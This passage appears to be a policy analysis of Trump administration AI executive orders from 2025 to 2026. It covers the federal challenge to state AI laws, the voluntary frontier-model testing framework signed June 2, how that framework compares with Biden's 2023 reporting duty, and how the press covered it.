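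The task force therefore has to persuade judges, one law at a time. One of its arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The order's funding conditions are also open to challenge, because agencies generally cannot add conditions to grants without authority from Congress. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said of the order's legal theories, "I don't think they work very well." The order could still lead some states to drop bills rather than risk a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. In IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology predicted that the Commerce Department's review would create more uncertainty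 than the state laws, and he expected politics to guide it.

Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a national law for Congress. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) reported that their proposal would spare lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters and a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply to the proposed law, not to the task force, although Sacks said the administration would not fight child safety laws.

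The order is less deregulatory than its reputation suggests. It asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would replace conflicting state rules. Depending on its terms, the standard could restore some of the transparency lost when Biden's order ended. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that at the signing Trump spoke of "a central source of approval" for developers, though no federal approval process for AI models existed.

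The order drew opposition from both parties. In Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell called the order "overly broad", and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, accused Sacks of misleading the president. The administration published its proposal for a national law in March 2026. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called the proposal "essentially a wish list" for a divided Congress.

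The Hill (2025) covered the signing in an unsigned newsletter item, so the framing may not be Shapero's. China is much more prominent in it than in her July and September pieces. Trump argued that the United States had to be as unified as China, where President Xi Jinping has the only vote. According to the item, the White House and its Silicon Valley allies believed that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation amid "fierce competition with China". The item ended by paraphrasing state lawmakers, who argued that they were better placed to regulate a fast-moving technology, given how often Congress had failed to pass laws on social media and privacy.

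## The return of government model testing in 2026

Until spring 2026, Trump's AI policy was largely to remove federal rules and try to stop states from writing new ones. His advisers began to reconsider after Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said the model could find security vulnerabilities that were decades old. That ability could help a bank repair its systems or help a hacker break into them.

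### From Mythos to a planned order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy, but she helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Sacks, who favored a hands-off approach, had left the White House earlier that year to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

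On May 4, news broke that the White House was considering an order to create a working group on oversight of new models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The next day, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their new models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under Biden, so testing did not depend on a new order.

Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In Fortune's technology newsletter, Nusca (2026) wrote that Trump's team was close to implementing many Biden-era policies.

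Amid this speculation, Wiles wrote on X on May 6 that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity. Shapero opened her story the next day with that phrase, according to QOSHE, an aggregator that lists the opening lines of her articles. Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) connected the statement to the open questions of whether the government would screen new models and whether it would ease its feud with Anthropic. Wiles's statement resolved neither question, since officials could screen every company's models without favoring any.

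### The poll of Republicans

On May 14, Shapero reported on a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit whose director had called Trump's January 2025 order a placeholder. The group gave the results to The Hill first. In *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), she wrote that 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing before release.

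The answers in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026) add up to 750 respondents. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than four percentage points, so the wording of the answers matters more than sampling error. The most popular answer was that the law should require "independent security testing" for the most advanced systems. The voluntary option had companies testing "their own systems". Respondents therefore had to decide both who should do the testing and whether it should be compulsory. None of the three answers described voluntary testing by the government, which Trump's draft order would offer a week later.

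The preceding question, which was about "Big Tech companies", may also have influenced the answers. Respondents chose between a quotation from Sacks, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and one from Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent's was chosen by 71 percent and Sacks's by 12 percent, with the rest unsure.

The poll is good evidence that few Republican voters wanted to leave testing entirely to the companies. It is weaker evidence of support for the White House's plan, although the sponsor titled its press release *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. Shapero's headline was closer to the poll question because it referred to mandatory testing, not the White House.

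### The order Trump pulled

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21, then called it off a few hours before the start. Trump told reporters, "I really thought [the executive order] could've been a blocker" (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026, *Trump abruptly punts AI executive order*). He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way.

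A draft of the order obtained by The Hill would have set up a process for companies to volunteer their models for government testing for up to 90 days before release. The draft emphasized that testing was not mandatory, but a former Trump White House official asked, "what is to say it stays that way?" The official spoke anonymously for The Hill's May 22 newsletter, Shapero and Nazzaro's *What Trump's switch on AI order says about WH divides* (2026). The newsletter reported that Trump had reversed course after speaking with industry leaders, including Sacks, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly spoken with him too. According to Lennett, Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

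Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had not really wanted to regulate AI in the first place, so lobbying may not be the whole explanation.

Shapero and Nazzaro described a "deeper divide in the White House" over how to oversee AI without stopping its growth. Politico identified three camps. Sacks wanted less regulation so that American companies could move faster than China's. According to The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael were more cautious and feared that too little regulation would lead to sloppiness that rivals could exploit. Bessent and Wiles wanted minimal regulation but also voluntary early access to new models. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, summarizing Politico's report, noted that the pulled order largely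 followed their approach.

The May 22 item quoted only Trump and the former official, both of whom had doubts about the order. It previewed a longer weekend report in The Hill, *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026). Shapero and Nazzaro both signed the newsletter, but the aggregator lists the full report under Nazzaro's name only.

The same applies to the May 29 newsletter, Shapero and Nazzaro's *Where things stand between tech executives and Trump* (2026). It presented AI policy partly as a matter of personal relationships. Musk had fallen out with Trump the previous June but had just joined him on a state visit to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had clashed with the administration earlier in the year, which Shapero and Nazzaro considered unsurprising given "his personal politics and the company's safety-first approach". The longer version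 again appeared under Nazzaro's name.

### What Trump signed on June 2

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news story reposted by the University of Georgia, reports that senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely. Sacks negotiated from outside the White House. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a source told Axios Sacks had secured the shorter testing period and a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one.

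Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize defending these systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. The Treasury Department also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws they found and decide which to fix first. Without coordination, several organizations might search for the same flaw while nobody distributed a patch for a more dangerous one.

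Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up this process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
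3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The text counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government one week would still fit the framework.

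Trump added that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This rules out using the order to create an "FDA for AI", but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from signing a different order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the same section nevertheless provides the basis for a workable mandatory system.

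### Comparison with Biden's reporting duty

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. For example, GovCIO Media's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security* reports that Biden had the Defense and Homeland Security departments test the use of AI to find flaws in government software. The two presidents' approaches to frontier models differ more.

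| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's testing framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Interim threshold of 10^26 training operations | Classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Reports, including red-team results | Access to the model |
| Timing | Ongoing, from the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
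| Main dangers | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Leading agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Biden's reporting requirement gave officials earlier warning, but they had to rely on what companies told them. Trump's framework lets officials examine the model themselves, though only late in its development and only if the company agrees. Trump's threshold measures danger more directly than Biden's, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

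Because the definition of a covered model focuses on hacking, it would exclude a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a pathogen. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still test such a model under a separate agreement with the developer.

Trump's framework is closer to those voluntary agreements than to Biden's reporting requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. The June order put security agencies and the Treasury in the lead and gave the institute a consulting role.

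The Congressional Research Service also cautioned that major developers might decline to take part in the new framework and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse. It added that collecting sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems could make those systems a target. On July 2, when the clearinghouse was due, a White House official told Axios only that the administration was "on track" to meet its deadlines.

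Critics disagreed about how voluntary the framework would be. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said it was voluntary and therefore did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI. Lennett quoted both.

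Events that summer gave Thierer's worry some support. By early July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration also imposed export controls on an AI model in June, and a legal technology company sued over the controls' harm to its developers in Canada. Dean Ball, whom Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) calls the primary author of the AI Action Plan, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration took these steps outside the June order's voluntary framework, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a model would have had to consider them.

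### "Scaled-back" or a "shift"?

Shapero's June 2 story was headlined "Trump signs scaled-back AI executive order". The same day, Scientific American published Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Bond and Shivaram's public radio report, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), described "a shift from the administration's hands-off approach". These reports are compatible because Shapero's headline suggests less oversight than in the May draft, while the other two suggest more than under Trump's earlier policy.

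The changes to the draft show the industry's influence. After executives and Sacks objected, Trump withdrew the order, and the version he signed allowed a third as much time for testing as the draft had. CyberScoop also described significant concessions to industry in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

However, the headline could make the revision sound larger than it was. Lawfare's editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says the signed text was nearly identical to a leaked draft. The story reposted by the University of Georgia also reported few substantive changes besides the shorter period. It says the earlier proposal would have required companies to provide access, which would make the retreat much bigger, but the draft obtained by The Hill and the passages quoted by Lennett both made access voluntary. Trump also set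 up a new system of tests, though "scaled-back" alone could suggest that he had weakened an existing one.

The order is a change from the administration's earlier stance. In January 2025, Trump revoked the main federal requirement for frontier developers without replacing it, whereas the new order asked them to let security agencies examine their models. But this comparison leaves out the lobbying, and the word "drastically" exaggerates how hands-off the earlier policy was. The AI Action Plan had already called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and three large developers had agreed to testing a month before the order.

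Public radio's term "AI safety order" may also mislead. The word "safety" does not appear in the order's text, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Trump's policy as being about cybersecurity and national security rather than broader safety concerns. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted Trump's partnership with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and repeated Wiles's line about winners and losers.

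Unlike the headline, Shapero's opening line focused on Trump directing federal agencies to "shore up their defenses" against more advanced AI. That fairly describes most of the order's instructions, though model testing was the part Trump's advisers had fought over.

### "Super Intelligence" and the industry accord

According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), Trump signed an order on September 29 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under the order, agencies would use the term for AI in general, including systems far below that level.

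Technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House the same day. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) described it as a voluntary safety pact. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. No Shapero story on the order or the accord has turned up.

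In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent among its other members. Bessent had been among the first in the administration to raise concerns about Mythos, and the June order had already given his department a leading role in testing frontier models.
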